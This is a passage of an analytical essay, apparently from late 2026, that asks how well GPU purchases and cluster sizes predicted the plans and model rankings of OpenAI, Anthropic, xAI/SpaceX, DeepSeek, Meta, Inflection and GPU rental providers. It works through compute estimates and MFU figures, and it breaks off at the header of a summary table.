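OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled again in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. An analyst who assumed that training compute grew in proportion to OpenAI's total computing power would have wrongly predicted an increase.

Earlier GPT releases had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. According to Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP of pre-training to continue that trend. OpenAI had enough chips for this on paper. Its fleet at the end of 2024 was equivalent to about 384,000 H100s, and in 90 days at 35% MFU it could have done:

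384,000 × (989 × 10<sup>12</sup>) × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP

But that would have used all of OpenAI's chips for three months, leaving none for users or experiments. The chips would also have needed connections fast enough to work together on one job. OpenAI also had reason to doubt that another very large pre-training run was the best use of its chips. Epoch's Josh You told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

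Epoch still considers it likely that the whole project of developing GPT-5 took more compute than GPT-4.5, once experiments are included.

### Anthropic's spending in 2026

The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Tom's Hardware uses the prospectus to estimate how the company divided its spending on compute and infrastructure.

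| Use | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (52%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

OpenAI's spending shifted towards inference between 2024 and 2025, but Anthropic's shifted towards R&D over the following year, even though its revenue grew fourteenfold. Anthropic has said its customers wanted more computing than it could supply, so it could presumably have sold more of its capacity. Keeping so much for itself is good evidence that it gives high priority to developing models, and much stronger evidence than buying the same chips would have been.

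However, the 66% may overstate the share that went to R&D, because it includes Anthropic's own use of Claude, some of which is ordinary office work or coding that has little to do with training a new model.

According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic uses one pool of compute for all its work and hasn't disclosed how it decides what share each use gets. The company also buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. It says this helps explain why its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. When a company orders chips that early, even its executives may not know how many will be used to train models.

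The split may have changed again over the summer. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. About half of that went to compute under short-term commitments, which Rijo (2026) puts at $5.0 billion in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic rents at short notice, and at higher prices, when demand exceeds the capacity it has already arranged, so some of the extra spending probably went on serving customers.

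There is less evidence about the other leading developers. Google says it expects just over half of its AI computing to go to its cloud business in 2026. OpenAI has postponed its own share sale, which also delays the publication of a prospectus like Anthropic's.

Anthropic's figures don't separate final training runs from other R&D, and Epoch has limited data on the training compute of closed frontier models released since early 2025. OpenAI's 10% from 2024 is still the best public estimate of the share of R&D spending that goes to final runs at a leading developer.

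## What did Elon Musk's GPU purchases show between 2023 and 2026?

Elon Musk's companies provide the longest public record for checking what GPU purchases reveal. They went from a reported 10,000 GPUs in April 2023 to, by Musk's count, about 780,000 in September 2026. Outsiders drew conclusions about his plans at almost every stage, and there is now enough evidence to say which conclusions were right.

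### The Twitter purchase

Business Insider's April 2023 report relied on anonymous sources who didn't name the type of chip, and DataCenter Dynamics pointed out that the buyer could have been either Twitter or Musk himself. The only clue to the chip type was the estimated price, in the tens of millions of dollars, or less than $10,000 per GPU. Reported H100 prices started at about $20,000, so either the GPUs were an older type or the estimate was much too low.

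The purchase also seemed to contradict Musk's public position. A few weeks earlier, he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. His spending and hiring turned out to be better evidence of his intentions than the letter. Signing it was free, but the GPUs were a large expense for Twitter, which had reportedly fallen $70 million behind on payments to Amazon's cloud business. Musk had also begun recruiting AI researchers, including Igor Babuschkin, who had recently left Google's DeepMind.

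Musk's GPU purchases were enough to conclude in April 2023 that he meant to train a large language model, but they gave much less reason to expect a new frontier developer. Fox Business' *Elon Musk buys thousands of GPUs for Twitter A.I. project* cited sources who suggested that the project might improve Twitter's search or advertising. Neither use would need a model as good as OpenAI's.

Musk announced an AI company, xAI, in July 2023. It was separate from Twitter, and Igor Babuschkin was among its founders. xAI introduced its first Grok chatbot that November. In xAI's own tests, Grok's model scored higher than GPT-3.5, which had powered the original ChatGPT, but lower than GPT-4.

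It is unclear what became of the 10,000 GPUs. Globaia's *datacenter buildout*, which tracks data-center construction, lists 11,000 H100s and about 1,448 A100s that xAI was using in Atlanta by early 2025. Twitter had a data center in Atlanta in 2023, but the listed chips may well be different from the 10,000.

### Colossus 1, Grok 3 and Grok 4

In 2024 xAI took over a closed Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and turned it into the data center now called Colossus 1. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reports that xAI installed 100,000 H100s there in 122 days, a pace that Nvidia's Jensen Huang called "superhuman". Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives a roughly matching timeline, with construction starting in late April 2024, about 25,000 H100 equivalents in place by August 11, and 100,000 by September 2.

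That made it the world's largest AI data center by computing power. It overtook a Google site with about 80,000 H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI, and remained the largest until Amazon's Indiana campus passed it in June 2025.

Colossus 1 was much better evidence of ambition than the Twitter purchase. Its chips were connected to work on a single job, which would have been an unnecessary expense for a company that only wanted to improve search. xAI also had no other obvious use for so many chips. As late as September 2025, Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that xAI had yet to earn any meaningful revenue from outside Musk's companies. Someone who concluded in September 2024 that xAI would soon train a frontier model was right.

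By February 2025 the site had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, and xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs at once. xAI released Grok 3 that month. An early version ranked first on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. Grok 4 followed in July and ranked first on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. In less than two years, xAI had gone from well behind GPT-4 to the top of both rankings.

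Computing power at Colossus 1 did not always match the number of chips. Epoch estimates that it fell by about a quarter, from 276,000 H100e in July 2025 to 209,000 in September, when the owner had removed some of the chillers and a third electrical substation was not yet connected. It recovered in November. A count of GPU purchases would not have shown the drop.

In September 2025, Ontiveros and colleagues judged xAI to be "squarely in the frontier-AI race" and in a position to overtake most rivals on computing power. They based this largely on Colossus 2, xAI's second and much bigger site in Memphis. They counted 119 chillers there in August, only six months after xAI bought the building. But they warned that xAI still had to raise the money for most of the GPUs.

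### A gigawatt in January

In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 was running. Hardwareluxx's *Colossus 2 Supercomputer*, a German news report, lists 1 gigawatt of power, about 550,000 Nvidia GB200 and GB300 GPUs, and an expansion to 1.5 gigawatts by April. xAI also said that its two Colossus sites together exceeded the equivalent of a million H100 GPUs and that it had begun training Grok 5, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish news report *xAI, gigavat ölçekli Colossus 2 süper bilgisayarını hizmete aldı*.

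Epoch AI disagreed within days. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed enough cooling equipment for about 350 megawatts. Epoch said this could not cool 550,000 of the GPUs at full power even in winter, and expected the site to reach a gigawatt in May. The site was also short of electricity. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* describes a later analysts' estimate that it had only about 0.4 gigawatts of generating capacity in January.

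The best evidence against Musk's claim came later from his own company SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026 and had to describe the site in a filing when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* matches the stages in that filing to its satellite images. The first stage was about 110,000 GB200s drawing roughly 210 megawatts, and Epoch dates the second, another 110,000 GPUs, to April. So in January, Colossus 2 probably had about a fifth of the GPUs that Musk announced.

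| Date | Musk's claim or target for Colossus 2 | Epoch's estimate of IT power | Epoch's estimate of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 1 GW running | 239 MW | 278,000 H100e |
| April 2026 | 1.5 GW | 490 MW | 556,000 H100e |
| June 2026 | – | 946 MW | 1,112,000 H100e |

Adding Colossus 1 brings Epoch's January total to about 554,000 H100e, a little over half of what xAI claimed. Colossus 2 wasn't yet the biggest AI data center either. Sites used by Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft had between 370,000 and 470,000 H100e that month.

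Yet the site did come close to a gigawatt in June, five months after Musk announced in January that it had, and became the largest in the world. Colossus 2 missed his April target of 1.5 gigawatts, and on Epoch's figures its IT power was still below that in December.

### What 11% utilization means

By the start of May 2026, reporters had learned of an internal xAI memo about how well the company was using its GPUs. The Information, following an earlier report in Business Insider, wrote that xAI had around 500,000 GPUs and that its model FLOPs utilization (MFU) had recently been about 11%. A researcher at a rival company called this "appallingly low", but admitted that most of xAI's competitors found it hard to exceed 40%.

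MFU measures useful output against theoretical speed, so a chip that is busy all day can still have a low MFU. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 89% of the chips were idle, as some readers thought. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, for example, equated it with about 60,000 GPUs in use.

The kind of work matters as well. Suppose a developer keeps every GPU busy, with a fifth of them pre-training a model at 35% MFU and the rest doing reinforcement learning at 5%. The average is:

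(0.2 × 35%) + (0.8 × 5%) = 11%

The memo's 11% average could mean that every GPU was running at about 11%, or that two-thirds were switched off and the rest were running at 33%. The first is at least plausible for xAI, which had relied heavily on reinforcement learning since Grok 4. Idle time probably contributed too. According to The Information, training comes in bursts, with researchers pausing to study results before they decide what to run next.

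The figure still undermines estimates of xAI's training capacity that were based on its GPU count. At 11% MFU, 500,000 GPUs do as much useful calculation as about 157,000 similar GPUs at 35%, so an analyst who assumed 35% would have overestimated xAI's output about threefold. The figure surprised people partly because xAI had a reputation for setting up its GPUs the way Nvidia recommends.

In November 2026 Musk said that engineers, some from SpaceX's Starlink satellite business, had rewritten the systems for reinforcement learning and inference in C and C++. The rewrite could raise MFU and recover some of the lost output if the old software was the bottleneck.

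### Why SpaceX rented out Colossus 1

On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts. Ji reports in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* that Anthropic was rationing access to its products because demand had grown so quickly. Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" earlier that year. He now said that its staff had impressed him, and that he was willing to lease the site because his company "had already moved training to Colossus 2".

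The timing supports Musk's explanation. By Epoch's estimates, Colossus 2 had twice as much computing power as Colossus 1 by April, all of it on newer chips. But his explanation doesn't account for why the company had no better use for the older site, which could still have run experiments or run Grok for its users.

The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* summarizes a Bloomberg report that gives a less flattering reason for the rental. SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced Grok models on three sites at once. When it tried to connect Colossus 1 to the other two, more than ten miles away, it ran into delays, which aging network equipment made worse. Colossus 1's mix of older and newer GPUs also made it harder to use in one large job. Light travels ten miles through optical fiber in less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the equipment probably caused more of the delay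 than the distance did.

Bloomberg's account is compatible with Musk's and helps explain why training moved. xAI had already run very large training jobs at Colossus 1, so the site still had some use for training on its own. Its faults matter less for inference, which can run on small groups of identical chips. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* reports that Anthropic, a tenant, uses the site for inference.

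Weak demand for Grok explains why SpaceX didn't use the site for inference itself. The Next Web reports that downloads of the Grok app fell from 20 million in January to 8.3 million in April, and that Grok converted users into paying customers at a fifth of ChatGPT's rate. The night before Anthropic's announcement, xAI gave customers two weeks' notice that it would shut down several older Grok models. Willison (2026) wondered in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* whether those models had been running at Colossus 1.

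Money must have helped too, since SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Next Web puts Anthropic's rent at $1.25 billion a month. That probably covers more than Colossus 1, because Anthropic also booked part of Colossus 2. If it covered only Colossus 1, the rate would be about $6.20 per H100e-hour, more than three times what Epoch estimates Anthropic paid in 2024. Google agreed to pay SpaceX another $920 million a month for computing power.

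Musk described the Anthropic deal as a 180-day lease that either side could cancel with 90 days' notice, and said SpaceX "might need it back at some point". The deal has since grown, and Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's commitments could reach $120.5 billion through 2029, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026. Anthropic can still cancel with 90 days' notice once fixed periods end in January and March 2027.

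### Did SpaceX leave the frontier?

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, called the rental "a blow to the idea that Grok will remain a frontier model". He argued that a company trying to stay at the frontier doesn't give up capacity for training or inference. Business Insider's source had treated buying GPUs as a sign of commitment in 2023, and by the same logic, renting them to a competitor should be a sign that the commitment has weakened.

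The argument is partly persuasive because computing power was scarce and Anthropic was a direct rival. But SpaceX had given up only about a third of its capacity, by Epoch's April estimates, and had kept the newer part. Willison corrected the early rumor that xAI was abandoning its own models, although he later added that Anthropic and Google had booked further capacity.

The next two Grok models were evidence against Mollick's view. Grok 4.5 came out in July and ranked fourth on the Intelligence Index, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.5 is so cheap compared to Fable 5 and GPT 5.5* (2026). SpaceX trained it on "tens of thousands" of GB300s, less than a quarter of the GPUs that Epoch estimates were at Colossus 2 by June. Grok 4.6 reached the frontier in August, three months after SpaceX rented out Colossus 1. It scored 61 in Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence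 frontier* (2026), level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind two Anthropic models at 62 and 63.

Grok soon fell behind again. Artificial Analysis made its index harder in September and again in October, so only the rankings can be compared across versions, not the scores. In the October version, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic and OpenAI models in the top five and a Google model sixth. IT之家 reports that in late November no Grok model was in the overall top ten on Arena, the successor to Chatbot Arena. Grok 4.7 entered Arena's separate ranking for website coding in 29th place.

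On November 10, even Musk ranked xAI's unreleased Grok 4.8 below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which he called "a masterpiece", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*. He predicted that Grok 5 would surpass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. By then, a year would have passed since xAI said it had begun training Grok 5.

Mollick's forecast therefore looks better in December than it did in August, but his reason looks weak. SpaceX had far more computing power in November, when Grok trailed, than in July 2025, when Grok 4 led.

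### The plan for 1.44 million GPUs

In September 2026 Musk said that SpaceX would add 660,000 GB300s by the end of the year, in three batches of 220,000. Tom's Hardware worked out the resulting total:

| Site | GPUs | Status in September 2026, according to Musk |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 230,000 of mixed types | Operating, rented to Anthropic |
| Colossus 2 | 550,000 GB200s and GB300s | Operating |
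| Expansion | 660,000 GB300s | Due between September and late December |
| Total | 1,440,000 | |

If each of the newer GPUs counts as about 2.5 H100e, the whole fleet would equal roughly 3.3 million H100e. Google, the largest owner, had about 5 million at the end of 2025. The first batch was due within a week of Musk's statement and the second in November. He expected the third in December only "if we get lucky".

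ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range*, a Russian news report from November, lists where SpaceX planned to put the GPUs. Three Colossus 2 buildings would hold 770,000, and two new sites in Mississippi another 420,000. One of the new sites, Gun Range, is meant for training, and the other, a former warehouse for Spam tinned meat, for inference. Photographs in November showed buildings on land that had been bare a few months earlier, but Tom's Hardware noted that the photographs didn't prove there were GPUs inside.

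By early December, SpaceX was well short of the total. Tesla Mag's *Colossus 2 doublera « d'ici 30 jours »* (2026), a French news report, cites 1,246 megawatts as Epoch's latest figure for Colossus 2. At June's power per chip, that is enough for about 580,000 GPUs. The site would have had 990,000 if Musk's first two batches had arrived on time.

SpaceX's own figure is a little higher. Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3* reports that the company had 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity across all its sites on September 30, up from 0.6 a year earlier. Subtracting Colossus 1 leaves enough capacity for roughly 630,000 GPUs at Colossus 2, if SpaceX measures power the way Epoch does.

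A lack of electricity may have kept some GPUs from running. At the end of November, the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power company, connected Colossus 2 to its grid. Musk said this would supply almost another gigawatt, but Skidmore (2026) notes in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* that the utility hadn't confirmed the amount, and that it is unclear how much of SpaceX's hardware is operating and how much is only installed.

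On December 6 Musk said that Colossus 2 would roughly double in size in about 30 days. That would take it to roughly 2.5 gigawatts, or nearly 1.2 million GPUs, which is close to what he had promised for the end of December. Going by what happened in January, Colossus 2 will probably reach that size, but later than he said.

The plan alone isn't enough to answer Mollick, because SpaceX may rent out many of the new GPUs. At $6.20 per H100e-hour, Anthropic's $3.1 billion a month would pay for about 700,000 H100e, or a fifth of the planned fleet. At $2.50, which is closer to an ordinary rental price, it would pay for about 1.7 million, or half. Google and Reflection, the developer of the Beam model, also rent capacity. Musk has said that prices for large, well-connected groups of GPUs are rising sharply, which gives SpaceX a reason to build them even if it never trains another model.

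### What the purchases predicted

The 2023 purchase and the early work at Memphis correctly signaled that Musk would build AI models and that he would do it on an enormous scale, respectively. The gigawatt Musk claimed in January 2026 was about four times the site's working capacity, but observers who dismissed it as a bluff would have been wrong by the summer.

The scale of the purchases was a much less reliable guide to how Grok would rank. Musk's company has owned the world's largest AI data center twice. The first time was from September 2024 to June 2025, when Grok 3 reached first place on Chatbot Arena. The second time began in mid-2026, and within five months Grok was missing from the top ten. An observer could not have predicted that absence, or a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 11%, from the purchase totals.

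The purchases were also misleading about who would use the chips. SpaceX's AI division brought in about $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) reports that its AI income comes mainly from renting out data-center capacity. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's total revenue, or about $5 billion. Anthropic's spending on computing under short-term commitments was the same that quarter, so most of it probably went to SpaceX.

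In 2024 an observer could reasonably assume that xAI would use any GPUs it bought to develop Grok, because xAI had no GPU rental business. A SpaceX order in late 2026 is weaker evidence of a plan to train a leading model, even if it is ten times as large as an xAI order from 2024.

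## What did other large buyers do with their chips?

Liang Wenfeng, a Chinese fund manager, assembled about as many GPUs as Elon Musk reportedly bought for Twitter, and did so two years earlier. Few people outside his industry noticed, and some who did thought he was wasting his money. His company DeepSeek later alarmed investors around the world.

### High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s

Liang's fund, High-Flyer, uses computer models to trade shares. 于's *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), a translated interview with Liang, describes how the fund gradually grew from 100 GPUs in 2015 to 1,000 in 2019, and then built Firefly II, a supercomputer with about 10,000 A100s. High-Flyer began building Firefly II in 2021 and invested 1 billion yuan in it.

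One of Liang's business partners later told the Financial Times that Liang had talked about building a 10,000-chip cluster to train his own models, according to Fortune (2025). "We didn't take him seriously," said the partner, who thought only giants such as ByteDance and Alibaba could do it. Many people assumed Liang's fund, High-Flyer, wanted the chips to predict prices, and others thought they were for a hobby. In May 2023 High-Flyer named its new AI company DeepSeek, and Liang said its goal was human-level AI.

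People didn't believe Liang when he told them what the chips were for, and the purchase alone may not have been enough for anyone to work it out. Liang said in the interview that trading would have needed only "a few cards", but he was recruiting for DeepSeek at the time and had reason to stress the research. Other trading firms were also buying GPUs in bulk. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2023), a widely read survey of the chip shortage, lists Jane Street, JP Morgan, Two Sigma and Citadel as financial companies whose orders started at hundreds of A100s or H100s and rose into the thousands. None became known for a leading language model.

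A cheap network is also poor evidence that a buyer has no plans to develop AI models, since High-Flyer later became a developer and had not paid for the fastest connections. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), the company's own description of the cluster, reports that its engineers used the version of the A100 that plugs into a standard server slot and wrote software to make up for the weaker connections. They got 80% of the performance of Nvidia's own A100 system and roughly halved the construction cost.

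### DeepSeek's 2,048 chips and its whole fleet

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a model that came close to the best of the day. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, according to the unusually exact figures in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market that calculates just as fast but exchanges data with other chips more slowly.

| Stage of V3's training | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
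|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100-hours, eleven times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek's V3, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) describes Llama's results as comparable or worse. When R1, a reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3, unsettled stock markets in January 2025, many people took the $5.6 million reported for V3's training run to be what DeepSeek had spent on its technology. They inferred from a small training run that DeepSeek had few chips, the reverse of the usual inference from chips to training runs.

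Outsiders thought DeepSeek's fleet was far larger. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* quotes Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, guessing that it had more than 50,000 "Hopper GPUs". In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s and was hiding them because they violated US export controls. Baptista notes in a Reuters report that Wang gave no evidence. The two claims differ because "Hopper" also includes the H800 and the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China, while Wang was referring only to H100s, which Chinese companies were not allowed to buy.

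SemiAnalysis later estimated in more detail that DeepSeek had access to around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s and had ordered many more H20s. It put the total cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion.

DeepSeek's figures for V3 are believable by themselves. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that takes:

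6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

The H800s could have done 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 2.664 million chip-hours at full 16-bit speed, so the run needed an MFU of about 35%. DeepSeek did part of the work in 8-bit, which makes that MFU easier to reach. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict V3's training time and got 2.5 million chip-hours, about 10% below the reported total. Anyone can check the number of weights, because DeepSeek published the model, but the only source for the number of tokens is DeepSeek's own claim.

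A company with a large fleet may also use only a small part of it for a training run. If SemiAnalysis was right about the 20,000 H800s and H100s, they would supply 175 million chip-hours in a year, and V3's training would have used 1.6% of that. Pre-training would have occupied about a tenth of the chips for 54 days. The rest could meanwhile run experiments, serve DeepSeek's users or support High-Flyer's trading, and SemiAnalysis says the two companies used their GPUs for all of these. OpenAI's final training runs likewise accounted for about 7% of its compute spending in 2024.

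The dollar figures differ for a similar reason. The $5.6 million is what it would cost to rent 2,048 chips for about two months, while the $1.6 billion is the price of all the servers. Buying only those 2,048 chips would have cost around $58 million at the average 2024 price of an H100.

None of this proves that the large estimate is right, because V3's training would look the same whether DeepSeek owned 5,000 chips or 50,000. SemiAnalysis's total also needs explaining, since 20,000 chips at the average H100 price would cost only about $560 million. The H20s, older chips and the rest of the servers would have to account for the remaining billion or so.

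DeepSeek's own description probably added to the confusion. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) contrasts "just 2,048" H800s with rivals' clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. But a rival's cluster may be running many jobs at once. A fairer comparison for V3's 2,048 chips is the roughly 16,000 H100s Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Liang had said in 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but bans on advanced chips were. His complaint suggests that 2,048 H800s were not enough for everything he wanted to do.

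There is no reliable public count of DeepSeek's chips for 2026. Epoch AI's dataset groups Chinese owners together, so it has no separate entry for DeepSeek. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes Chinese developers as short of computing power, with perhaps a tenth of what the leading American companies have, but bases this mainly on spending by MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). A count of DeepSeek's legal purchases would leave out any smuggled or rented chips. Anyone estimating DeepSeek's total today has to start from SemiAnalysis's old figures and guess how much the total has grown since.

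On paper, the 2021 cluster that Liang's business partner hadn't taken seriously was big enough to train V3. At 35% MFU, its 10,000 A100s could do the required 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in five weeks, or a little over six if High-Flyer's cheaper design ran at 80% of normal performance. But Liang didn't have the methods, the data or the team in 2021.

### Meta's target of 350,000 H100s

On January 18, 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would have about 350,000 H100s by the end of the year, or the equivalent of about 600,000 including its other chips (Reuters, 2024). The headline of SiliconANGLE's *Meta plans to buy 350K Nvidia GPUs to build artificial general intelligence* (2024) gives the common interpretation of the planned purchase. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task.

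Zuckerberg had stated Meta's aim himself, so there was little need to infer it from the company's chip purchases. Tom's Hardware's *Meta will have 350,000 of Nvidia's fastest AI GPUs* (2024) quotes him as saying that Meta was training Llama 3 and building "massive compute infrastructure" for what came next. Meta followed through, releasing Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, building a cluster of 100,000 H100s later that year and setting up an expensive new AI lab in 2025.

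The headline was much less accurate about where the chips would go. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours, which 350,000 H100s would supply in less than four days. Meta couldn't have trained it that quickly in practice, but its largest published model of the year needed only a small share of the planned fleet's capacity. Meta also needed chips for experiments and for its recommender systems, which outside analysts thought still took about half of its GPUs in mid-2025.

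The order also did not make Meta a leader. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e by the end of 2025, far more than its 2024 target, yet in May 2026 Epoch AI described it as spending heavily to try to catch up. An observer in January 2024 could have correctly concluded that Meta wanted to build leading models, but Llama progressed less than 350,000 H100s might have suggested.

Zuckerberg said Meta would have 350,000 H100s at the end of the year, but SiliconANGLE misreported this in its headline as a plan to buy that many. The 350,000 includes any H100s Meta already owned, so adding it to an earlier count would count those chips twice.

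### Inflection's planned 22,000 H100s

Inflection AI was in some ways a purer test, because it had no social network to run. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started it in 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. Its main product was Pi, a chatbot it presented as friendlier than other chatbots. In June 2023 Inflection AI announced $1.3 billion in new funding, from Microsoft and Nvidia among others, and said it was building the largest AI cluster in the world, with 22,000 H100s. It would spend most of the money on the cluster, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft-Backed Chatbot Maker Inflection AI Raises $1.3bn*.

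In June 2023, Inflection had only about a sixth of those 22,000 chips working. Inflection AI's *Announcing our collaboration with NVIDIA and CoreWeave on MLPerf* (2023), published that month, puts the cluster at just over 3,500 H100s. They were already useful, completing a standard training test in 11 minutes. In August, Suleyman said that all 22,000 would be running by December.

Some observers grouped Inflection with OpenAI and DeepMind. The online essay *Inflection.ai is a major AGI lab* did so partly because of Inflection's computing power, which the author estimated in three ways, with results that differed by a factor of about a hundred. One calculation assumed that each H100 ran at 10,000 trillion FLOP per second, ten times the chip's 16-bit speed. At the correct speed, 3,600 H100s provide 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second, very close to the author's central estimate of 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>.

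The essay's conclusion was reasonable at the time. In November Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023) introduced a model that the company called the second most capable in the world. Inflection had trained it with about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on 5,000 H100s and said it would train larger models on its full planned cluster of 22,000. At 35% MFU, the full cluster could have done about 5.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days, nearly three times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.

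Inflection AI never released the larger models. In March 2024 its *Inflection-2.5* described a model that approached GPT-4's performance with 40% of the training compute. If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, Inflection-2.5 took about 8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, no more than Inflection-2. Later that month Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the company's 70 employees. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million* (2024) reports that Inflection was trying to shed some of its computing capacity and wanted a partial refund from its cloud provider, CoreWeave.

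Suleyman told Bloomberg that Inflection hadn't found an effective business model. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later examined the deal, and its findings largely supported his account. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), Pi was broadly as capable as many competing chatbots, but Inflection had been unable to increase or keep its users as rivals had. Microsoft had also just hired nearly all of Inflection's development team, which the CMA treated as the core of any such business.

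Inflection's chip plans were sound evidence of what its founders wanted to do, but not of whether people would use Pi or whether the staff would stay if they didn't. Understanding AI's *The fall of Inflection makes me more skeptical of "scaling laws"* says that 22,000 H100s weren't enough to save the company. More H100s probably wouldn't have helped, because its problem was a lack of customers.

### Clusters for other people's models

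In October 2023, four months after Inflection's announcement, a new organization called Voltage Park revealed that it had 24,000 H100s, bought for roughly $500 million with money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Jed McCaleb. At 35% MFU for 90 days, these chips could do 6.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, slightly more than Inflection's full cluster. Someone who knew only the chip count might have mistaken Voltage Park for another frontier developer.

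But its chief executive told reporters that it would rent the chips out. Reuters' *Crypto billionaire's nonprofit buys $500 million of AI data center chips* (2023) describes a plan to ease the chip shortage with cheap short-term and long-term rentals. *More Cloud GPUs on the Way* gives a price of $1.89 an hour. At that rate, a fully booked chip would earn back its purchase price of about $21,000 in 15 months, before electricity and other costs. Silicon UK's *Nonprofit Plans To Lease 24,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs For AI* reports that any profit would go to McCaleb's charity, the Navigation Fund.

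Voltage Park was still renting out H100s in 2025, as planned, in clusters of one to more than 4,000 GPUs, according to Sacra, a research firm that profiles private companies. Its chips added to the world's capacity for training models, but other companies used them for many separate projects. An analyst who treated Voltage Park as a developer with 24,000 chips would have been wrong about both who was training models and how large the training runs could be.

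The investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross had set up something similar on a smaller scale. Their Andromeda cluster cost around $100 million, and they offered promising AI start-ups access to it in return for shares, according to Time. Gross compared it to a very hot pizza oven that each start-up needed only once or twice, to train its basic model. Upstarts Media's *The $1.5B Compute Startup Helping AI's Hottest Companies Find GPUs* reports that the cluster had more than 4,000 GPUs by early 2024 and that its users included the voice company ElevenLabs and the video company Pika.

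Friedman and Gross joined Meta in 2025. Andromeda might have ended as Inflection did if it had depended on their plans to build a model, but it became a separate company and raised money in 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 billion. It now finds GPUs at many cloud companies, tests them and rents them on to AI developers. Nanos, Nishball and Patel compare it to a part-time purchasing department for start-ups in *Andromeda*.

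Upstarts Media also reports that Andromeda leased its capacity from CoreWeave and other providers, so the two investors had not bought a large stock of chips. A list of GPU "purchases" that included both Andromeda and CoreWeave could therefore have counted the same chips twice.

### Correct readings, missed signals and false alarms

| Buyer | Chips | Reading at the time | What followed | Result |
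|---|---|---|---|---|
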